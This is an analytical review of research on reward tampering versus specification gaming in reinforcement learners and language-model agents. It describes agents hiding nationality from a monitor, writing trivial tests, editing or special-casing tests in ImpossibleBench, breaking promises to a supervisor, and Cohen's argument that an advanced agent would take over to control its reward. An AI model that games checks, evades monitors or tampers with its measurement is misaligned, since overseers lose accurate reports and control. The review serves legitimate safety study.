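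At every step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other. If k is the action it asks about, the reading it receives is

δ(s, k) + c,

where δ(s, k) is the real approval and c is whatever the agent's tampering has added. The crucial assumption is that c depends on the state that the agent's real action produced, and not on the question.

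Suppose there are three possible actions. Gathering apples gets an approval of 1. Moving a block gets 0 but adds 6 to the next reading. Pouring bleach down the drain is worthless, but the supervisor mistakenly gives it a 2.

| Action in question | Real approval | Average reading if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average reading with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather apples | 1 | 1 | 3 |
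| Pour bleach | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Move a block | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the agent takes each action a third of the time. The tampering then adds an average of 2 to every reading, whatever the question, so it doesn't favour any action, and the agent switches from moving blocks to pouring bleach.

The original set-up did not include the bleach, but the result follows from the proof. Under the assumption about c, Uesato and colleagues show that one version of their algorithm learns, on average, exactly as it would from uncorrupted approval, and that another converges on whatever the supervisor approves of most. Neither result corrects a supervisor who approves of the wrong thing. Of the designs considered here, this one most clearly removes one failure and leaves the other.

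Their experiments tested only the first half. The agents had to collect apples in REALab. The approval came from a network that had learned the task from true rewards, so it was accurate by design. An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
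| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward delivered directly, not through blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning and policy gradient are two standard families of learning algorithm. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% presumably comes from accidental knocks. The better decoupled agent had the same rate.

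Decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement over the standard agent, which used a form of Q-learning. Among the Q-learning agents, switching to short-sighted learning from approval cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and adding decoupling cut it further to 12%. The short-sighted agent without decoupling tampered only with blocks that lay in its way, as did the agent that learned from advice in the earlier REALab experiments. Short-sightedness should also discourage any other gaming that takes several steps to set up, so its effect isn't specific to tampering.

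The second row shows why a penalty isn't enough. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught all the tampering by a standard agent it had never encountered. An agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks, shifting each one slightly at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about c is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises the supervisor's approval of that same action. If an assistant flatters a rater until the rater comes to like flattery, later questions about flattery will get higher scores, and drawing the two actions independently won't cancel the effect. Human raters were already the hardest case for separating the world from its measurement, and in this case the remedy that separates tampering from gaming also fails.

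### MONA and the number of steps

A newer method from Google DeepMind builds on the same short-sightedness but drops the second action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to maximise its reward now plus the reward it expects later. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

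In the causal influence diagram for an ordinary agent, today's action affects tomorrow's state, and through it tomorrow's reward. In the MONA diagram, the agent does not maximise later rewards when it chooses today's action, so it has no reason to influence later states or rewards. It may still have a reason to influence the current state, reward and approval, for instance by misleading the person who gives the approval.

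Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. One, *Camera Dropbox*, is a small grid where the agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. The agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. If scoring once takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to score twice takes 30, the agent earns 0.90 the first way and 1.70 the second. An ordinary agent learns to block the camera, but a MONA agent doesn't, because blocking it earns nothing by itself and the overseer doesn't approve of it.

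Farquhar and colleagues describe this as tampering, though it is a less clear-cut example than REALab's blocks. The agent blocks the camera's view of the hole and so disables the rule that should have stopped it, but its reward remains a correct count of the boxes that went in.

The other two settings used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and had two steps each. In the first setting, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that passed them and did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same rewards, and both models tried writing trivial tests during training,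 but only the ordinarily trained model learned to do it.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

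The loan trick is closer to gaming than to tampering. The monitor read the real summary, and the program correctly recorded whether each decision matched the data. The easy tests are closer to tampering, since the tests are part of what measures the code. MONA prevented both. It also leaves both kinds of failure alone when they take only one step:

| | Gaming | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one step: MONA leaves the incentive | Writing code that simply lists the answers the tests expect | Misleading the person who is rating the current action |
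| Takes several steps: MONA removes the incentive | Hiding nationality in a summary for later use | Writing easy tests, or blocking the camera before scoring |

MONA therefore divides failures by the number of steps they take, and both gaming and tampering can fall on either side of that division. A MONA agent also won't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

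Its protection also depends on how the overseer determines its approval. In one version of the loan task, the overseer let a frozen copy of a model finish the job and based its approval on the result. The trick came back because the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to explore the range between approval based on perfect foresight and approval based on results. Heath reanalysed the original data and found that ordinary training of a small neural network led to the camera trick in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to none. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned approximation. The best version still produced no tricks, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. These were short pilot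 runs of at most about 3,000 training steps, against roughly a million in the original, so the agents may not have learned enough to do either the trick or the intended task.

### Tests on language models

MONA's two-step tasks directly test one of these designs on a language model, but they don't settle whether tampering and other Goodhart failures need different remedies, because MONA doesn't target tampering in particular. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of classic safety gridworlds to text and tested four language models on them. This set would be suitable for comparing the remedies because it includes both Tomato Watering, where an agent can corrupt its own observations, and Boat Race, where arrow tiles give reward even if the agent never completes the course.

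In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 but only 3.41 on the hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, it ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile. The prompts described neither the goal nor the reward, so these results are weak evidence that the model was trying to raise its score.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on some of the grids. They tried finer-grained credit for individual actions, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a setting that makes a model's choices more varied, but the failures persisted. None of these changes removes a motive to tamper. A better test would train one model with decoupled approval on both the tomatoes and the boat race, using an approval signal that overvalues the arrow tiles. If the argument for separate causes is right, the model should stop corrupting its observations but keep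 stepping on and off an arrow tile.

### What a selective remedy proves

The main evidence for separate causes is a proof that decoupled approval cancels a certain kind of tampering but does not correct mistaken approval. The experiments support the claim about tampering. Africa and Ting also found that the extra grade inflation in their models disappeared once the grade no longer set the reward, which is further evidence for separate causes. These results concern what training rewards, not whether a trained agent pursues reward at all, which is a separate dispute.

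MONA, quantilisation and direct learning can each help with both failures, but this is weak evidence against the argument. One treatment can help with two different problems, as paracetamol does when it lowers the fever in both malaria and typhoid. MONA makes long schemes unrewarding and quantilisation makes all extreme choices rarer, so it would be surprising if either worked on only one kind of cheating.

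People who classify tampering as causal Goodhart have a better reply. The designs that do single out tampering work by cutting a causal path to the reward, and one could treat any causal Goodhart effect that way. For example, the British could have cut the path from cobra breeding to the bounty by paying only for snakes that an official had seen somebody catch in the street, which would have been a remedy for gaming rather than tampering.

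But removing the motive to breed snakes takes different knowledge from removing the motive to tamper with a reward function. An official has to know which snakes the government wants dead, because killing street snakes and killing bred snakes both affect the reward through the state of the world. Designers who cut the path through the reward function need to know which tiles hold that function, but not whether diamonds are better than rocks, because the rest of the design works the same whatever those tiles contain. The difference is smaller for input tampering, because the agent needs its camera to do the job, and a reward based on its beliefs works only if somebody can specify which beliefs count as success.

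If a selective remedy is enough to establish a separate kind of failure, then tampering must also be split into several kinds, which the argument's supporters don't want. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no motive to rewrite that function, but it would still tape fake diamonds over its lens. A version of this agent that plans for changes to its reward function won't flip a tile to raise its score, but it will walk around the user to prevent a correction. By this standard, rewriting a reward function, protecting it from correction and deceiving it would each be a separate kind of failure.

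## Would a capable reinforcement learner take control of its reward or sensors?

Those designs remove a motive to tamper, so designers need them only if their agents would otherwise have that motive. Everitt and colleagues ask whether a capable enough reinforcement learner will always find a way to shortcut its reward signal. The answer affects whether tampering belongs in a separate category, because gaming depends on the flaws of a particular reward function. An agent rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain, while one rewarded for hitting blocks goes in circles, and nobody could predict one trick from the other. If both agents would also take control of the program that reports their score, the same prediction would apply to every reward function, including a perfect one. But if agents tamper only when something in their training happened to encourage it, tampering depends on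 the particular system, as gaming does.

### Rats with a lever

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. Rats with electrodes in certain places, such as the septal area, pressed the lever again and again. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy calls direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre "wireheading" and concludes that the corresponding problem in self-improving machines remains unsolved above a certain level of capability.

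The rats did take control of something like their own reward, but the experimenters had built the lever and put it within reach. A rat also had to press it once, by accident or with help, before it had any reason to press it again. It is not obvious that an animal or a machine would look for such a lever.

### A box that rewrites what the agent sees

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it could control its own inputs. They modelled their agents on AIXI and placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action, which affects the world, and a program, which the box runs on whatever the world sends back:

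what the agent observes = program(what the world sends).

At first the program passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they try to maximise.

The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations, so it can tell the box to replace that number with 1. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box has an expected reward of at least p per step. Not using it has an expected reward of at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent could earn the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). For example, if r is 0.8, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 83% sure that the box exists.

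The *goal-seeking agent* gets one point when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the point loses half its value with each step of delay. Suppose the goal is to see the view from a mountain, which takes ten steps to climb, and the box can produce the right images in three. Climbing is worth 2⁻¹⁰. If the agent thinks the box works with probability p, faking the view is worth p × 2⁻³, so the agent will fake it when p is more than 1 in 128.

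The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It tells the box to show something predictable.

The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It learns nothing from pictures it has made up, so Ring and Orseau argue that it would not consistently use the box.

They present these results as "statements" with "arguments", because not all of them are rigorous proofs. The fact that three such different agents all cheat is less telling than it may seem, because all three have a score that depends on observations the box can supply. The box can supply a high number or a predictable picture, but not new information about the world. The knowledge-seeker might still be unsafe to put in charge of a building, since it could learn a good deal by burning it down. Hibbard's belief-based reward is meant to avoid the same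 problem as the knowledge-seeker does, but Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that it requires an accurate model of the world. An agent that mistakes one object for another may harm itself while doing a harmless task.

Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's code. A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can get the maximum reward at every step as long as its code stays intact. They argue that, under certain conditions, its best plan is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. One condition is that it can fake the reward while still seeing the real world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice, because using the box means replacing what they see, so they can no longer watch for danger.

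The argument concerns agents that choose actions by calculating future reward. Such an agent unsurprisingly prefers a guaranteed maximum reward, as in Africa and Ting's lemma about wireheading.

### A camera pointed at a number

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a capable agent would work out for itself that it could interfere with its reward. They don't give the agent a delusion box. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

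Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect that reward. Because the metric itself has no flaw, any failure must arise between the display and the agent.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced so far:

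- *distal*: the reward is the number on the box;
- *proximal*: the reward is the number that the camera sees.

The agent can compare the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper has 0.9 written on it, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal one predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9. It can then get the most reward by controlling the camera's input. People would presumably try to stop it, so its best long-term plan includes making sure they can't.

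Cohen says that this conclusion depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that it can do well without asking what earns reward |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents that somebody has designed to plan differently, as Cohen has done in theory |
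| It does not start out thinking the distal hypothesis far more likely | Chess, where "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a story about a computer on planet Earth |
| The test is cheap | Agents that care only about their next few rewards |
| Some course of action would let it take over the world | An agent sealed in with its operator until the task ends |
| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | An agent not much more capable than the people opposing it |

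Some of these assumptions depend on one another. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step, controlling the camera would earn 1 a step if the proximal hypothesis is true, and testing that hypothesis takes one step in which the agent earns nothing. If the agent gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, it gives up 0.6 in reward for a 1% chance of adding 0.4 to every later reward. The test is worthwhile if more than 0.6/0.004 = 150 steps remain afterwards, so an agent that plans five steps ahead won't run it. If the agent gives the hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance, more than 1.5 billion steps must remain.

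Designers might try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by holding it up themselves during training and pressing a button that marks the reward as false. But the proximal hypothesis would still fit the training data with a small change, which is that the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Cohen thinks that enough complications of this kind might make the hypothesis too elaborate for the agent to give it much weight, and would like researchers to investigate.

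Cohen assumes that even an agent that only wants to hold up a piece of paper would try to take over, because people would switch it off if they caught it, and it would lose all its later rewards. An agent that couldn't win would therefore avoid doing anything that looked bad. This makes the argument hard to test, because far-sighted agents should show little visible tampering until they are capable enough to get away with it. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter nevertheless conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

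Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this failure because it suggests that a more careful designer could have specified the reward correctly. In the example, the designer did specify it correctly, and the agent still covers the camera. The perfect-reward thought experiment showed only that tampering remains possible when the metric is perfect, while Cohen argues that it is likely.

### Why a trained agent might not want reward

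All six assumptions are about an agent that chooses its actions to get reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reward is not, in general, the optimisation target of an agent trained by reinforcement. He was thinking mainly of policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which let a neural network act and then adjust it so that whatever led to well-rewarded actions becomes more likely in similar situations. The resulting network may contain nothing that aims at reward. A host of the podcast Hear This Idea compares the process to breeding dogs. A breeder who always keeps the best performer in a litter will get better performers, but the dogs need not know that anyone is choosing among them.

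In Turner's example, somebody presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins when this happens, so training strengthens that processing. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that pressing the button itself would make it more likely to do so again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it aims to have the rubbish put away, it has a reason not to press the button, because it might turn into a robot that presses buttons and ignores rubbish. Similarly, people often avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become somebody who lives for the drug, even if they believe it would feel wonderful.

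Turner argues that selecting agents for getting reward need not make them reward-seekers, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the same training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Similarly, people use contraception even though evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants.

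Mathematical results show that some learning algorithms converge on the policy that earns the most reward, even if that policy involves tampering. These results typically require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that no real robot could explore like that, since it would soon destroy itself.

Training can reinforce tampering only if the agent tampers during training. Suppose an untrained agent has a one-in-a-million chance of tampering in each episode, and that chance stays the same until it first tampers. Over 10,000 episodes, the chance that it ever tampers is about 1%. In the other 99% of training runs, the algorithm has no tampering to reinforce, however large the reward would have been. Turner suggests keeping the reward button away from a robot until the robot can understand what pressing it would do.

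Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its reward, because it is defined as a reward maximiser, but doubts that trained networks become more like AIXI as they improve. Turner rejects the starting point of Cohen's argument more than any single assumption on Cohen's list. Cohen would describe the disagreement differently, because Cohen says in the interview that "it just wants to win at chess" and "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. In Cohen's terms, Turner thinks training usually leaves an agent strongly biased towards something like the distal hypothesis, while Cohen doubts that such a strong bias would survive in a capable agent working on varied tasks.

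Turner's argument refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. But it doesn't rule out that training could produce them, because if a network already has some tendency to think about reward, training could strengthen that tendency like any other.

### Planning, exploring and reading about reward

Cohen's main reply begins with an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't rely on habits from earlier games, so it has to treat something it sees, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. If it can also interfere with the display, it has a reason to do so. Cohen thinks an agent is unlikely to become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it. Cohen calls evolution a slow and fairly crude optimiser. It could not prepare people for sperm banks before sperm banks existed, whereas a training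 program with a model of the world can test a policy on imagined situations.

The argument that a capable reinforcement learner would take control of its reward or sensors is most convincing for agents that have to infer their goal from a score. It is weaker for a language model whose user describes the task in words, although those words are also an observation that the model could misread or manipulate.

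Other critics object that Turner generalises from one family of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern argued, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. The clearest candidates are planners, which predict how much reward each course of action would bring and choose the one that would bring the most. A planner doesn't have to discover tampering by chance during training, because it can work out in advance that tampering would bring more reward.

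For planning to lead to tampering, the planner's model has to include the measurement channel. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, plans many moves ahead, but its model contains only the board, so it can't consider rewriting the result. The planner also has to value the reward it will actually receive, which the current-reward-function agents don't. Ring and Orseau defined their reinforcement learner to meet both conditions.

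Another reply is that Turner may be right about how agents learn but wrong about how rarely they would stumble on tampering. If the chance per episode is one in a thousand rather than one in a million, an agent is almost certain to tamper at least once in 10,000 episodes, and training can then reinforce it. REALab made tampering easy to discover by putting the reward blocks where the agent walked. A language model that writes code on the same computer as its tests may be in a similar position.

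Unlike Turner's robot, language models have also learned a great deal about rewards and graders from their training text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, admits to having overlooked this in 2022 and gives it as one of three reasons for now thinking reward optimisation more likely. Another is that a model may have picked up the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may come to act on it. The third is that getting a language model to prioritise almost anything, including reward, looks easier than Turner expected.

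Commenters on Turner's essay disagreed about how easily a model would learn to overwrite its reward. One thought a model would hardly ever get the chance in a professionally built training system. Another found it quite plausible, since many people would probably try wireheading if it worked reliably. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers some evidence that models don't automatically learn to cheat. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and found it harder than expected to train models to use the exploits with reinforcement learning. They suspected that the Qwen 3 models they used, unlike OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, don't readily generalize cheating from one problem to another.

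Opportunities to tamper may also continue after a product's release. *Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* observes that learning and acting are separate only if training stops. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, does both at once, so it could stumble on tampering years after release and have that behavior reinforced.

### Cheating without wanting reward

By 2025 language models were cheating on coding tasks often enough that people asked Turner whether this refuted the original argument. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In *reward optimisation*, a model tries to raise its numerical reward for its own sake, for instance by making its reward function always return the largest possible number. In *specification gaming*, it finds unintended ways to produce highly rewarded work, such as writing the expected answers into a program.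 Turner thinks nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, and notes that in an experiment by Anthropic, a model that could edit its own reward function almost never did so.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* draws another distinction, between training that reinforces bad behaviour because the reward function is flawed and a model cheating on a task someone has given it. A model can cheat on a task even when there is no reward.

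Turner's distinction is about motive, so it doesn't match the distinction between gaming and tampering. One commenter raised a case in which a user asked a model to make a function run as fast as possible, and the model overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another commenter thought the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera. If so, this was input tampering, but the model may only have been trying to produce the low number the user had asked for. A system can therefore tamper with a measurement without pursuing reward, so tampering could be common even if Turner is entirely right.

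Another commenter takes a position between these two. They think o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, "wants" to solve the task, but that its idea of the task is closer to what earned reward in training than to what people intended. On this view, o3 might alter the testing code but probably wouldn't short-circuit its reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

We can't tell whether a model pursues reward from the reasons it states. A model that writes "I should do this to get a higher reward" may only mean that it should do well, and a model may act on its beliefs about reward without mentioning them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed those beliefs and observed how the model behaved. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends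 on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's work.

Two copies of the same model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents described a grader that rewards loops and users who prefer comprehensions. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

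Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences is important because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might assume that users like them too and write them to please the users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. When two of the other parties disagreed with each other, the average gap changed comparatively little. So training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

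o3 could complete another task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor not to use a restricted tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who value honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

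The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it trained on any of the documents, so the big change was that the model became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent, since both made the early version break far fewer promises.

The researchers checked the method by training models to please one known party, and on short coding tasks it correctly identified that party. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Their accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, adds that a similar version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less. It also explains why cheating and reward-seeking don't always occur together. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit without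 considering a grader, while a reward-seeker might behave perfectly because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

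These results are strong evidence that some language models represent the process that scores them and act on that representation, and that reinforcement learning can increase this behaviour. They count against the view that trained networks don't represent reward. But o3 broke its promise to finish a task and did not tamper with the grader. Turner's definition of a reward optimiser is stricter, and requires a system to reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The experiments with o3 didn't offer that choice. Turner has predicted that nobody will show ordinary reinforcement learning producing a system that chooses reward in this way more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

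### Several motives that look alike in training

A model that cares about its score might still not care about the number in the computer's memory. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that if training can produce reward-seekers, it can equally well produce several similar kinds of agent. Redwood calls them all *fitness-seekers* because they pursue something closely connected with being selected by training.

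One kind of agent pursues high reward for the current episode. Redwood expects that if such an agent found a bug that let it overwrite the reward used to train it, it would do so even if the tests failed and the official log showed a low score. A second kind tries to get the training process to reinforce its current action, whatever happens to the rest of the episode. A third tries to influence how the deployed system behaves, and would give up reward for that. It might leave the reward alone if tampering would get the agent replaced. When higher reward also makes an agent more likely to be selected, all three can behave in much the same way.

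Redwood proposes an "honest test" that could help tell them apart. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own training in an isolated container, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. An agent that cares only about its current reward should take the offer, even if it expects the developers to scrap it afterwards. Getting the model to believe the offer is difficult, because it might suspect that the developers would interrupt it and train it not to do this again. Training against the test could also simply teach it to be suspicious.

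Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. If so, whether a model wants reward may depend on the situation. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the kinds of task they tested.

### From motive to category

If Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are right, there is a good case for treating tampering separately. We could predict that a capable, far-sighted agent able to reach its measurement channel would try to tamper with it, whatever the metric measured, and improving the metric would not change that prediction. The argument also supports a broad category of tampering, because an agent that pursues a high number has the same reason to cover a camera as to rewrite a reward function. People who classify tampering as causal Goodhart could accept all this and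 treat tampering as a distinct subtype of causal Goodhart.

If Turner is right, two agents with the same reward function and equal access to it might behave differently because of what each tried in training. We would then need to know an agent's history to predict whether it will tamper, just as we do to predict how it will game its reward. The case for a separate category would have to rest on remedies. Turner's account offers some support for that case, because keeping the reward button out of reach during training prevents the agent from being rewarded for pressing it, but doesn't stop a boat from exploiting reward blocks in the middle of its course.

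The results for o3 suggest a third possibility, in which a model does whatever it believes will satisfy its grader. Such a model might game a badly designed test and deceive a careless judge for the same reason, so its motive would not be a reason to treat the two as different. It also might not replace the grader if it wants the grader's approval and not just the resulting score.

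## Do tampering and gaming come apart in today's AI agents?

Even if an agent has the same motive for gaming and tampering, one could still occur without the other in practice. One model might edit its tests, while another writes answers that pass them without solving the task. Locking the tests might prevent the editing but not the gaming, and a model that learns to game during training might never start to tamper. Checking any of this requires counting gaming and tampering separately, but most studies of cheating by AI agents report only a total. The most useful exceptions involve coding agents.

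### A tampering benchmark with gaming in it

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tried to single out tampering in advance, which they expected from more capable models. They define *measurement tampering* as a type of specification gaming in which an AI system interferes with several measurements to make it look as if it has achieved something it hasn't. They assembled four datasets and used them to test detectors, but did not train an AI to tamper.

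In one collection, short programs add objects to a vault or remove them, and the vault starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements report whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard, and whether the description of the contents includes the word "Diamond". A thief might leave a rock of the right hardness and rewrite the code behind the other two measurements. In another collection, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit. In some stories the AI makes the money, and in others it forges the evidence. GPT-4 then predicted what an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call to the bank and the list of transactions.

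The detector has to distinguish a real success from a faked one when all the measurements look good in both. Roger and colleagues point out that if an agent has to fool three instruments, it may fool only two, so mixed readings might be a sign of tampering. A detector that learned from mixed readings did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect.

The collection closest to everyday programming contains no tampering. It contains functions that pass their tests but are wrong, such as one that should add two numbers but doubles the first instead. That function passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody has touched the tests, and trying 1 + 2 would expose the mistake, so this is gaming, or a bug. None of the new detectors beat the simplest ones here. That might mean signs of tampering don't help find gaming, but it might also be because the models were worse at predicting the test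 results in this collection, or because it had no half-successful tampering to learn from.

### Edited tests and special-cased answers

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted different methods of cheating separately. They took problems from two established coding benchmarks and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. For example, where the correct count for one input is 2, the changed test requires 3. In a second version of each task, the tests contradict each other by requiring two different answers for the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken the instructions.

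Agents used four methods. The last column of the table shows what would happen if somebody ran an untouched copy of the same tests (the re-measurement test).

| Method | What the agent changes | Untouched copy of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | The tests | Fails |
| Special-casing | Its program, which recognises a test and gives the answer it expects | Passes |
| Keeping count | Its program, which answers differently the second time it gets the same input | Passes |
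| Overriding comparison | Its program, whose answers count as equal to whatever the test compares them with | Passes |

Editing the tests is tampering. Special-casing is closer to gaming, and resembles Volkswagen's trick with the official emissions test. Overriding comparison is harder to classify, because the agent changes only its own program, but the test uses that comparison to check the answer. It may be more like putting a picture in front of the camera.

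On the contradictory version of the larger software tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated about equally often, at 54% and 50%, but their methods differed a great deal. Zhong and colleagues had another model sort the cheating runs by method. For GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, each of the four methods accounted for more than 14% of each model's cheating runs. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. In the version with a single wrong test, the OpenAI models mostly special-cased, while the others again mostly edited the tests.

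How much read-only tests reduce cheating depends on how often the agent cheats by editing the tests. Suppose an agent cheats on 50 tasks and doesn't switch methods when the tests become read-only. If it had edited the tests in 40 of those tasks, ten cases of cheating would remain, but if it had edited them in only ten, 40 would remain. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1 but did not eliminate special-casing or overridden comparisons. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, since an agent can hardly special-case a test it can't see, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary problems.

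Another measure let agents flag a task for a human and stop. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. These rates combine all kinds of cheating, so it is unclear whether edited tests or special-cased answers became rarer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 also covered impossible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues note that the company did not disclose how it built or scored them.

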